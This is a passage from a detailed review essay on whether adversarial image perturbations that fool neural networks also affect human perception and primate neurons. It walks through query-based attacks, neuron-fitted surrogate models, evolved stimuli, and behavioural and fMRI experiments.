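People who attack commercial networks have a similar problem, because an online service returns answers but not gradients. They have become very good at limiting the number of queries they need. Score-based attacks use the probabilities that the service returns, and decision-based attacks use only the label. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the best score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks need thousands.

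*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), one of the most query-efficient score-based attacks, does not estimate a gradient. It changes a square patch at a random place in the picture and keeps the change only if it makes the model less confident in the correct answer. Nearly every attempt uses the full perturbation budget. On ImageNet, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier score-based attack under the ℓ∞ norm.

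These query counts don't by themselves rule out an attack on a brain. At five pictures a second, 3,000 queries take ten minutes, and at three seconds per button press they take about two and a half hours. But the counts come from networks, most of them undefended, that return exactly the same numbers every time they are given the same picture.

An attack that accepts or rejects each change depends on measuring whether the change helped. If adding a square to the image moves a neuron's response by a tenth of the noise, comparing a single showing with and without the square gives the right answer only about 53% of the time. Some defences for networks add similar randomness to the output. Javeri and colleagues object that a determined attacker can average it out with more queries. The same is true of a brain in principle, but in practice the attacker would run out of queries first.

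People also don't return probabilities. A viewer answers "dog" or "cat", and can't report that the probability of "dog" has fallen from 93% to 92%. The experimenter could estimate this probability by collecting many answers, but near 50% it takes 2,500 answers to get the standard error down to one percentage point. Each query of a score-based attack would then require thousands of trials. A decision-based attack needs only the viewer's answer, but it takes thousands of queries, and occasional careless answers would disrupt the search.

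### A target that changes during the attack

A network stays the same through a million queries, but a person remembers earlier images. Someone who has just seen a clear photograph of a dog will probably recognise the dog in the next 500 versions, whatever the attacker does to them. This is hard to avoid because the pictures in a query attack are nearly identical. Using a new viewer for each query would solve the memory problem, but the attack would then target people in general rather than any one person's weaknesses.

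Neurons also adapt, meaning that their responses tend to weaken when a stimulus repeats. Guo and colleagues shuffled their pictures so that a photograph and its altered version appeared an average of 25 minutes apart. At that spacing, an attacker could show versions of one photograph only about twelve times in a five-hour session. The attacker could work on thousands of photographs in parallel, but each attack would advance very slowly.

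Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) report many of the other practical limits in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*. Their monkeys received a drop of water or juice for keeping their gaze on a small spot while two to seven pictures appeared. As the monkeys lost motivation, the experimenters had to reward them more often. Sessions lasted one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep working.

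Even a cooperative monkey doesn't keep its eyes perfectly still. Ponce and colleagues accepted any gaze within one degree of the spot the monkey was supposed to look at. In a picture 224 pixels wide that spans 8 degrees, the size Guo and colleagues used, one degree is 28 pixels. An attacker who adjusts one pixel therefore can't be sure of stimulating the same part of the retina twice.

Electrodes can also start picking up a different mix of neurons. Ponce and colleagues had to discard the first part of one experiment for this reason, and parts of two others after they adjusted the threshold for counting spikes. Permanently implanted electrodes are steadier. The team found that the same site's preferences among picture categories on different days correlated at more than 0.89. Slow changes therefore needn't ruin an experiment that lasts a few days, but they could ruin an attack that lasts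 months.

Researchers also can't easily add more subjects and electrodes. Each monkey in that study had surgery to attach a head post, several weeks of training, and a second surgery to install the recording equipment. An animal-care committee had to approve the procedures. In people, doctors generally implant electrodes only for medical reasons, such as finding the source of epileptic seizures, so researchers have to work with whichever patients and brain areas the treatment involves.

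### Borrowing the gradients of other networks

Since attackers can't get a brain's gradients, the easiest alternative is to use those of a surrogate model. Elsayed and colleagues designed their pictures on ten networks with six different architectures, following the gradient until the networks as a group favoured the chosen wrong class. They did this entirely on a computer, so they could use all the human trials to test finished pictures.

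If pictures designed to fool networks also sway people towards the chosen class, and suitable controls don't, people and networks must share a weakness. Elsayed (2021), in *Adversarial examples for humans*, describes the effects on people as significant but much smaller than those on networks. This gap doesn't measure how much more robust people are, because the attacks were designed against networks and then transferred to people. The method also can't find a weakness that only brains have, except by luck.

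### Fitting a surrogate to recorded neurons

Researchers can make the surrogate more like a particular brain by training it to predict that brain's responses. They record neurons while an animal looks at ordinary pictures, fit a network to the recordings, and use the network's gradients to design new pictures, which they test on the same animal. The computer runs the millions of queries needed to design the pictures.

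Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, did this in V4, the area before IT. They modelled each neural site using the internal activity of AlexNet and synthesised patterns that the model predicted would drive the site strongly. The patterns pushed real sites beyond the activity that natural pictures produce. The team also had some success controlling whole populations of sites independently, though they describe the method as "not yet perfect". Because of noise, even this approach required many showings of each picture. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses the recordings, reports 31 to 51 showings per picture.

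In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker and Sinz and their colleagues applied the same idea to the primary visual cortex of mice. They used a microscope that detects neural activity as changes in fluorescence, which let them record more than 2,000 neurons at once in each of five mice. It went like this:

1. On the first day, a mouse saw about 5,000 photographs, for half a second each, and a further 100 photographs ten times each. With the gaps between pictures, this takes about an hour and a half.
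2. Overnight, the researchers trained a network to predict the responses of all the neurons. The network also received the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running, which the researchers could measure but not control.
3. For each of 150 neurons, they started from a random image and followed the network's gradient to the picture that should excite the neuron most.
4. On later days, they showed these pictures to the same mouse.

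The network captured about 78% of what could be predicted about the neurons' responses, given the noise in the recordings. Of the 750 neurons tested in the five mice, 569 responded more strongly to the designed pictures than to pictures from a simpler, linear model. The difference was statistically significant for 228 of them, while 10 other neurons responded significantly more strongly to the linear model's pictures. In one mouse, the researchers also searched 5,000 new photographs for the patch that should excite each neuron most, matched to the designed picture in size, position and contrast. The designed picture excited 114 of 150 neurons more than the patch did.

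Ninety minutes of recording thus gave the researchers usable gradients for thousands of neurons. Measuring those gradients one pixel at a time would have taken longer than a mouse lives. A later study of the same brain area, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, shows that researchers can also use such models to find changes to a picture that leave a neuron's response largely intact. Smaller random changes reduced the response to about 55% of the level that the designed pictures produced.

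But neither Bashivan and colleagues nor Walker and Sinz set out to find adversarial examples. As Guo and colleagues point out, these studies put practically no limit on how much the picture could change. The studies show that a fitted surrogate can be used to find powerful stimuli among all possible pictures, but they don't show that a small change to a photograph can produce one. To test that, the experimenter has to start from a photograph and limit how much it can change.

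The quality of the surrogate matters more under a small budget, because the attack then depends on fine details of the gradient. Walker and Sinz went through the loop only once, but suggested that further passes could test pictures near the optimum. Guo and colleagues later updated their model of monkey IT from one day to the next. Even good surrogates make errors. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, fitted a model to about ten IT sites at a time and used it to alter photographs subtly. These photographs changed the sites' activity strongly, but generally by less than the model had predicted.

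A measured effect is therefore only a lower bound on adversarial sensitivity. It applies only to the sites the researchers recorded and reveals little about what the animal sees.

A version of this method for people uses brain scans instead of electrodes. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images or synthetically generated images* combines an image generator with a model that predicts the activity of whole brain regions. To choose suitable kinds of images, the researchers ran 100,000 generated images through the model without having to show them to anyone. The method avoids surgery, but a region's average activity reveals little about its individual neurons, and the generator makes new images instead of small changes to a given photograph.

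### Evolving pictures without a gradient

Ponce and colleagues searched directly on the brain, without a model of the neuron. To make this feasible, they had to shrink the space of possible pictures. They used a generative network that turns 4,096 numbers into a colour picture 256 pixels square, so the search had 4,096 dimensions instead of 196,608.

Each experiment began with 40 grey textures, each generated from a list of numbers. A monkey saw each picture once, and the experimenters ranked the pictures by how strongly the chosen IT site fired. The lists for the top ten pictures went into the next generation unchanged. Another 30 lists were made by combining pairs of lists, with higher-scoring lists more likely to be used. Each new list took about three quarters of its numbers from one list in the pair and the rest from the other, and each number then had a 25% chance of a random change.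 The experimenters repeated this for up to 250 generations, or 10,000 synthetic pictures.

Firing increased significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes a second depending on the animal. Effects that large are visible despite the noise, even when each picture is shown only once. In 25 experiments, the responses to the best synthetic and best natural pictures differed significantly, and the synthetic picture caused more firing in 24 of them.

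The search didn't use a surrogate model of the brain, so its success can't be due to errors in one. It also shows roughly how much a laboratory can achieve by querying neurons directly. But the evolved pictures aren't small changes to existing ones. The search set no limit on the size of the change, and a generator trained to imitate natural pictures is poorly suited to drawing the faint, pixel-level patterns that fool networks.

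Ponce and colleagues also say they don't know whether they found the best picture for any neuron, or whether a single best picture exists. Repeated runs on the same neuron gave similar but not identical results. Tests on artificial units are somewhat reassuring, since most pictures evolved for units in a relative of AlexNet activated their target unit more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the method more extensively on network units because the same experiments would be impractical with real neurons.

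Adapting the method to search for adversarial examples would require a limit on how much a photograph may be changed and a way to score each attempt. A neuron's firing rate works as a score because it rises gradually, so the experimenter can select small improvements, whereas a button press stays the same until the viewer changes their mind. The monkeys in these experiments only had to look at a spot, so we don't know whether the pictures that drove their neurons so strongly looked like anything to them.

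## Do images made to fool networks also sway people?

The easiest way to look for weaknesses that people share with networks is to show people pictures that already fool standard networks. Several teams have tried this since 2018, and most found some effect on people's choices. They disagree about how large the effect is and whether it has much to do with perception.

### Guessing the network's label

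The largest early set of experiments relied mainly on fooling images, which are patterns that show people no particular object but that a network confidently assigns to a familiar class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published a well-known collection in 2015, made with an evolutionary algorithm that kept whatever raised the network's confidence. One version of the algorithm produces regular shapes such as stripes and blobs, and another produces something closer to television static. AlexNet labelled the regular patterns "bagel", "pinwheel" and so on, often with more than 99% confidence.

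In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked whether people could work out these labels. They told online participants about a machine that looks at pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer for each picture. In the first of eight experiments, participants chose between AlexNet's label for a fooling image and a random label from the rest of the set. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

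A random alternative label makes the task easy, since anyone can match an orange-yellow blob to "bagel" rather than "pinwheel" by colour alone. So the second experiment paired the network's top-ranked label with its second-ranked one, such as "bagel" with "pretzel", and the third offered all 48 labels at once. A variant of the third replaced the story about the machine with the question "What is this?" The other four experiments used television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a misleading texture. In every experiment, at least 81% of participants agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

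Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this statistic reveals little about how much people agree with networks. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random matches the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. The chance of k matches by pure guessing is

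P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 48. This gives 37.2% for one match and 26.4% for two or more, so a group of blindfolded people would score 45%. A group whose members all disagreed with the network on 46 of the 48 images would score 100%.

Dujmović and colleagues went back to the same data and calculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed.

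| Pictures and answer options | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static: match a label to one of 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
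| Altered digits: 9 options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner: 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects: 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

None of the 335 people who chose among all 48 labels agreed with AlexNet on as many as half of the images. On average they agreed on about 10%, nearly five times the rate expected from guessing, but much of that agreement came from a small number of images. Some fooling images look like the labelled object, as the "chainlink fence" image does. Others share a colour or a curve with the labelled object, but also with many other objects. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

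AlexNet's label was the most popular human answer for only about a quarter of the images, and its average rank was ninth or tenth. Zhou and Firestone had reported that it was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The average rank and the 63% can both be right, because a few images for which hardly anyone chose AlexNet's label greatly lower the average rank.

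### Choosing the images and the answers

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, they showed people ten of the fooling images and offered four labels for each, the network's label and three alternatives. When the alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the researchers picked alternatives that shared a visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. For example, one image that AlexNet labels "volcano" contains a fluorescent orange curve, and people had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

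The choice of image mattered just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five fooling images for each label, and a separate group of people picked the ones that looked most and least like the labelled object. People's agreement with the network was far above chance for the best image and significantly below chance for the worst, although the network labelled both with equal confidence. People also did no better than chance, or barely better, on patterns evolved to fool a network that reads handwritten digits. In another experiment, the researchers used the gradients of two networks to make their own static-like images. People had to say which of three such images contained a given object, and no image produced agreement significantly above chance.

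The last experiment comes closest to a fair transfer test. Fooling one network is weak evidence that an image will fool another, let alone a person, so Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. People still chose that label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives were tempting. With the tempting alternatives, two randomly chosen networks agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

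Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that if an attack's noise is visible and the attack transfers between systems that recognise objects as well as people do, its images will tend to look to people like their target class. The 20 images looked more like their target than like a random object, but less like it than like the best alternatives people could think of, so whether they resembled the target depends on the comparison.

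The tempting alternatives aren't neutral either, because the researchers in the first experiment chose them by their own judgement. The 28.5% figure is therefore no more natural a measure of agreement than 74%. I think the two sets of results suggest that fooling images often contain cues people can see, such as a colour or a repeated line. These cues help a person narrow the options to a family of objects, while a network can use them to pick a single class out of 1,000.

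The participants in these experiments also weren't mistaken about what they saw. In the digit experiment, they had to ignore the digit they recognised and guess which other digit the network had reported. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. The output of a classifier that must always pick a label can't show that difference.

They also doubt that people could find the gibbon in the altered panda, even with only two labels to choose from. They attribute this to the eye's inability to resolve such faint patterns, rather than to how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail on changes that everyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

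### A fraction of a second

To test whether such attacks change perception, researchers have to alter photographs and ask people about the photographs themselves. Elsayed and colleagues did this in 2018, using the brief exposures described earlier. People make mistakes at that speed even on unaltered pictures, so a weak influence can show up as a change in the error rate.

Each session used one pair of classes: dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The budget was 32/255, which is large enough to notice on a screen. The ten surrogate networks received their input through the simulated retina described earlier, which blurs images towards the edges. The researchers kept only pictures that fooled all ten into giving the chosen wrong answer. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time on two other networks that were not used to design them.

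Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so a rise in human errors would prove little by itself. Elsayed and colleagues therefore flipped each perturbation upside down and added it to the same photograph. The flipped version has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the object. The flipped version changed the two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. If people make more errors with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, the cause must be how the perturbation lines up with the object, not the amount of noise.

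People made more errors with the upright pattern. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the same experiment and give a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. Many of the 38 participants were tested on more than one pair of classes, and accuracy was lower with the upright pattern in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and pair.

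The flipped control does not rule out that the upright pattern covers the parts of the photograph that distinguish a dog from a cat, while the flipped pattern misses them. People would then make more errors with the upright pattern without seeing anything cat-like.

The condition in which both answers were wrong closes this loophole. Participants saw, for example, an image of an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards either "dog" or "cat", at a slightly larger budget of 40/255, and had to answer "dog" or "cat". Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives no reason to prefer one animal to the other, so if the perturbation only did damage, people would choose the targeted class half the time. They chose it significantly more often than that in all three pairs. The bias was significant among fast answers but not among the slowest third. The perturbations therefore carried some information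 about the target class that people could use, at least when they answered quickly.

Dujmović and colleagues accept the result but stress that the effect was small. Human accuracy fell by less than 10%, while the networks misclassified most of the same pictures with high confidence. Veerabadran and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original experiment, also object that it allowed perturbations four times as large as is usual for CIFAR-10 and eight times as large as is usual for ImageNet. They add that participants, who had only two answer options, could not report seeing anything else.

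Veerabadran and colleagues also repeated the dog and cat test with 50 online participants who had unlimited time. The participants misnamed 13.5% of the pictures with the upright pattern and 8.9% of those with the flipped one. The researchers concede that part of the original effect may therefore come from the pattern hiding detail in the pictures. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that the attack works only on hurried viewers, though feedback in the brain may still play a role when people have longer to look.

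### Small budgets and unlimited time

Nearly all the evidence in a photograph of a dog points to "dog", so a faint perturbation is unlikely to change a viewer's answer. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by showing participants two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asking which looked more like a given class. The copies stayed on the screen until the participant answered. Both copies contain the same object, so only the perturbations can make one look more like the class than the other.

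They designed the perturbations using six networks and limited the change to each pixel value to 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. At each step of the attack, they randomly rotated, resized and shifted the picture so that the perturbations would still work on different screens and at different viewing distances. Three experiments used the paired design. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far the share of choices for the targeted copy exceeded 50%, across all four limits.

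| Experiment | The two copies | Question | People | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat photograph pushed towards "cat", and the same one pushed away from it | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | A photograph of something else pushed towards "cat", and the same one with the perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | A photograph of something else pushed towards "cat", and the same one pushed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks: which is more truck-like? | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

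Each design has a weakness that another one addresses. In Experiment 2, a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. Sharpening can't explain the result of Experiment 3, where the photograph doesn't show a cat. But two perturbations with identical statistics can differ in how visible they are, and people may have chosen whichever copy looked more distorted. In a separate test, the targeted copies did look more distorted, but the researchers found that this didn't account for people's choices.

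Experiment 4 gives the best evidence of the three because it shows the same two copies under both questions. Someone who always picks the sharper or the more distorted copy would pick the same one each time and show no bias overall, but people's choices changed with the question. However, the question is strange, and participants may not all understand it in the same way. For example, they might have to decide which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat.

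The bias grew with the budget, but it was already reliable at 2/255, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.18 to 0.20. Cohen's d divides the average effect by its spread across people, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. At this budget in Experiment 4, people chose the targeted copy 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. This comparison is much fairer than the usual one because both faced a transfer attack built with the same surrogates.

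Several checks make a trivial explanation unlikely. In almost all conditions of Experiment 4, the effects of individual pictures were roughly normally distributed, so a few odd pictures weren't responsible for the result. People weren't more sensitive to the more conspicuous perturbations. Pictures that biased an unused network more strongly also tended to bias people more strongly, but the rank correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.29.

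Elsayed and colleagues used a simulated retina in their 2018 experiment and suspected that it was important for transfer to people. Veerabadran and colleagues used it again but could not detect a reliable gain from it.

### Edges and shape

Veerabadran and colleagues also asked which kind of network makes the better surrogate. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over a picture and build up from local detail. Self-attention networks divide the picture into patches and exchange information between all of them. The visual system inspired only the convolutional design, so one might expect convolutional networks to share more of our weaknesses.

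The data weakly suggest that perturbations from self-attention networks sway people more than those from convolutional networks. In a version of Experiment 4, people chose the targeted copy 52.5% of the time when the perturbations came from self-attention networks and 51.5% when they came from convolutional networks, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.062). Experiment 5 compared the two kinds directly. In it, 396 people saw two copies of an image, one perturbed using each kind of network, and judged which looked more like the target class. Both copies had the same target class and a perturbation budget of 16/255. People clearly preferred the self-attention copies (Cohen's d = 0.91).

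The likely reason is that the self-attention model relies more on shape. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, it followed shape 46.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional model. Its perturbations also contained more edges, often along contours in the original photograph. People were more likely to choose the copy with more edges when the difference in edges between the two copies was larger, though the correlation was only 0.16. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues had informally noticed that their own perturbations often broke up the edges of objects or created new ones.

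However, Experiment 5 lacks the safeguard that made Experiment 4 convincing. Both copies were perturbed toward the class named in the question, so a participant who simply preferred the copy with more visible structure would produce the same result. The researchers ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but structure can influence a choice in other ways. The experiment shows that people respond to edges in a perturbation, but it is weaker evidence that the edges made the image look more like a cat.

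Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks share a sensitivity to subtle statistical regularities in natural images, and that the network's detailed architecture matters less. The success of two such different designs supports this conclusion but doesn't identify the regularities, apart from the partial clue about edges.

### Does visual cortex register what people don't report?

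A perturbation could also affect the brain without changing anyone's answer. Two teams looked for this with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Both used representational similarity analysis, in which researchers make a table of how much a brain area's activity patterns differ between every pair of pictures. They make the same kind of table for a network layer, or for altered versions of the pictures, and measure how well the tables correlate.

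Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned 14 people who saw 48 pictures of faces and objects for 300 milliseconds each. The pictures appeared unaltered, with random noise, or with perturbations from one of two white-box attacks that made a network call every picture a gibbon. Participants had to press a button whenever two pictures in a row were both animate or both inanimate. Average accuracy was 97.5% on unaltered pictures, 99.2% with random noise, and 97.7% and 96.6% under the two attacks. Neither accuracy nor response time differed significantly between conditions.

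In the scans, though, the dissimilarities for attacked pictures in several visual areas correlated with the network's dissimilarities for unaltered pictures, while those for random noise did not. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual cortex represents adversarial noise differently and that something further along the pathway corrects for it.

The evidence for this is weak. Brain and network responses didn't correlate significantly even for the unaltered pictures, where one would most expect a match. Across people and areas, the dissimilarities for unaltered pictures had small negative correlations with those for the altered versions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the signal was weak compared with the noise. The behavioural test was also insensitive. Half of the pictures showed human or animal faces, and a gibbon is animate too, so someone who saw a gibbon instead of a face would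 have given the same answer.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, scanned only three people, one of them a member of the research team, but showed each of them 1,200 pictures, counting repeats, compared with 384 in the study by Han and colleagues. They started with 40 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. For each one they made a perturbed version that AlexNet got wrong but people still recognised, and a fooling image that AlexNet assigned to the photograph's class but people saw as noise. They chose a crude method that left visible noise on the perturbed photographs, because a more efficient attack made changes so faint that people would in effect have seen the same photograph twice.

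Brain activity followed what people saw. In all three people and all five visual areas, from V1 to the lateral occipital cortex, the dissimilarities for the perturbed photographs matched those for the originals better than the dissimilarities for the fooling images did. The researchers also fitted 120 models that predicted brain activity from AlexNet's layers, using responses to the original photographs. Of these, 113 also predicted responses to the perturbed photographs better than chance, but only nine did so for the fooling images.

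But AlexNet showed the same pattern in most of its layers, even though its answers were the opposite of people's. Up to the sixth of its eight layers, the perturbed photographs resembled the originals more than the fooling images did, and the order reversed only in the output layer. A perturbed photograph is nearly identical to its original pixel by pixel, so we would expect similar activity in the early areas of any visual system, whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. The scans therefore can't show that the brain resists the perturbation. They also can't rule out a small response to it, because each measurement pools the activity of many neurons.

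### How large is the shared sensitivity?

With a perturbation budget of 2/255, people scored 2 percentage points above chance and the test network scored 35.3 points above it, a bias about 18 times as large. People's 52% is what we would expect if they guessed on 96% of trials and followed the perturbation on the other 4%. With a budget of 32/255, when people saw the image for less than a tenth of a second, the designed pattern raised their error rate by 4 to 9 points. These effects are small, though inattentive participants may have diluted them slightly.

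Such a small bias is detectable only because the experiments were large. The 389 people in Experiment 4 made about 37,000 choices in total. A single person's 96 choices have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so no participant could have noticed a 2-point bias in their own answers.

A bias of this kind can be reliable without anyone being fooled. In the paired design, the two options are otherwise evenly matched, so a slight influence can change which one people choose. In ordinary recognition, the object itself strongly favors one answer. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to name single pictures, even those with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

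A rough calculation shows that perturbations can sway people's choices while causing few extra naming errors. Suppose that each look at a picture gives a person some evidence for one class over another, with bell-shaped noise added. If people choose the targeted copy 52% of the time, the perturbations shift the evidence from a single look by about 7% of the noise's standard deviation. For someone who misnames 5% of unaltered photographs, this shift would raise the error rate to about 5.8%.

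Elsayed and Mozer (2024) presented the findings to a general audience in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, and "influence" is the right word for them. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that weak effects could still matter if someone produced them at very large scale, though they leave open whether an attack could, for example, make a person in a photograph seem more trustworthy. These experiments did not test such judgements. The bias at the smallest budgets also appeared when people compared two copies of one picture, which they rarely do in daily life.

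People and networks may be swayed by the same images yet still classify images differently, even when the networks are more robust. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained networks disagreed, and showed them to 60 people. Seventeen other robust networks agreed with a typical participant on 67.3% of the choices, while participants agreed with one another on 81.3%.

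The 2-point bias is only a lower bound on people's sensitivity to changes of 2/255, as is any result of a transfer attack. Standard networks respond strongly to patterns that people barely register, so much of what an attack changes by following the networks' gradients has no effect on a human viewer. An attack using a surrogate that ignored such patterns could make more changes that people see within the same size limit.

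## Can adversarially trained networks find small changes that alter what people see?

An adversarially trained network is the obvious candidate for a surrogate that ignores patterns people barely notice, because its training penalises it for relying on anything a faint perturbation can reverse. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an invented task whose correct answer, y, is either +1 or −1. One feature has the same sign as y 95% of the time. Each of the other features is y times a tiny number, η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it is nearly useless on its own.

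Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features and η is 0.04. Each has the correct sign only 51.6% of the time, but their average has the correct sign 99.997% of the time, so a standard classifier learns to use it. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.08 towards the wrong answer gives the average the wrong sign 99.997% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training makes a common type of linear classifier depend on the strong feature instead. The classifier is then right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

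An attack designed on the standard classifier uses its allowed amount of change to alter the weak features. If people rely mainly on strong features, this attack will hardly affect them, but an attack designed on the adversarially trained classifier has to change features that people also use.

Pictures made using real networks fit this account. When Tsipras and colleagues used the gradients of adversarially trained networks to change images by far more than the training budget, the results often looked like members of another class. Pictures made the same way with standard networks looked like noisy copies of the original. In an example from *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021), a bird becomes recognisable as a ship as the budget grows. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) shows similar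 pictures for networks made robust by smoothing their answers over random noise, so adversarial training isn't the only way to get such gradients. But Tsipras and colleagues judged their pictures by eye and called their experiments exploratory.

### Nine categories and two goals

Modest perturbations still change the answers of adversarially trained networks. If these networks resemble human vision closely enough, people should have similar weaknesses, and researchers should be able to use the networks' gradients to find them. Gaziv and colleagues tested this idea on people in 2023.

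The researchers used four versions of ResNet-50, a popular convolutional network: a standard one and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They grouped many of ImageNet's finer classes into nine familiar categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. For each photograph, they made one perturbation to disrupt the original category without targeting a particular new one, and eight more, one to induce each of the other categories.

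The 119 participants worked online. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a blank grey screen for another 200. Nine buttons then appeared in a random arrangement, and participants had unlimited time to choose the category that best described the picture. After ten warm-up trials, a session mixed 100 main trials with ten unaltered photographs and ten of the circles and triangles used to measure lapses. Participants received feedback only on unaltered pictures, so the feedback couldn't teach them what to answer on the perturbed ones.

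Someone who answers at random on a share γ of trials will press any given button by accident on γ/9 of all trials. If p̂ is the observed rate of an answer, the corrected rate is therefore

p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

With a lapse rate of 5%, for example, an observed rate of 57.6% becomes 60%. The supplement to the conference version of the study, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives a median lapse rate of 0% and a mean of 4.9%, so the correction made little difference.

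For comparison, the researchers showed the same pictures to the second network described earlier, which differs from the network used to design the pictures only in its random initialization.

### What people reported

When the network trained at a budget of 3 guided the changes, about 90% of human answers no longer named the original category at a perturbation budget of 30. Someone guessing at random among the nine buttons would miss it 89% of the time, so the pictures may simply have become unrecognisable.

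The targeted perturbations rule this out as a full explanation. At the same budget, participants chose the category the researchers had picked in advance about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 11%, and people who still recognised the original object would choose the target even less often. Participants misnamed 11.6% of unaltered photographs, so if those errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong categories, each would get about 1.5% of answers.

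Perturbations from the standard network had no targeted effect on people and disrupted their answers only very weakly. Blending in a real photograph of the target category did no better within the same budget. Typical photographs are about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 allows a blend of only about 23% new photograph and 77% old. This control shows that a faint overlay doesn't work, but it doesn't rule out that an image editor could find the same changes as the network, because an editor can replace one object instead of fading in a whole scene.

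Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large for people as for the second network to cause the same disruption. This gap was far larger when the standard network was the guide.

Stronger adversarial training helped, but only up to a point. The network trained at 1 was poor at finding changes that altered what people saw. The networks trained at 3 and 10 both led people to choose the target about 60% of the time at a budget of 30, but the one trained at 10 was less effective at disrupting the original category. Gaziv and colleagues also estimated the smallest budget at which people chose the target more than 10% of the time. It was 9 for the network trained at 3 and 11 for the one trained at 10. They list 47 for blending and 196 for the network trained at 1, although they describe searching only budgets from 0 to 30. Either way, neither blending nor the network trained at 1 reached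 the threshold within the range they call small.

The method also worked from other starting points. At a budget of 30, people chose the target 51% of the time when the starting images were non-ImageNet pictures of the nine categories, and 55% when they were arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. Starting from pure noise gave the highest rate, 70%, perhaps because there was no original object to compete with the new one. But many of the pictures made from noise weren't convincing, which suggests that people forced to choose among nine buttons can pick the target because of a vague resemblance, without recognizing the object.

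The targets could also be categories that the network had no label for. For each of nine new animals, such as koala and octopus, the researchers averaged the network's internal summaries of 60 pictures. They then perturbed photographs to move the photographs' summaries towards one of these averages. People still tended to choose the intended animal, though less often than in the main experiment.

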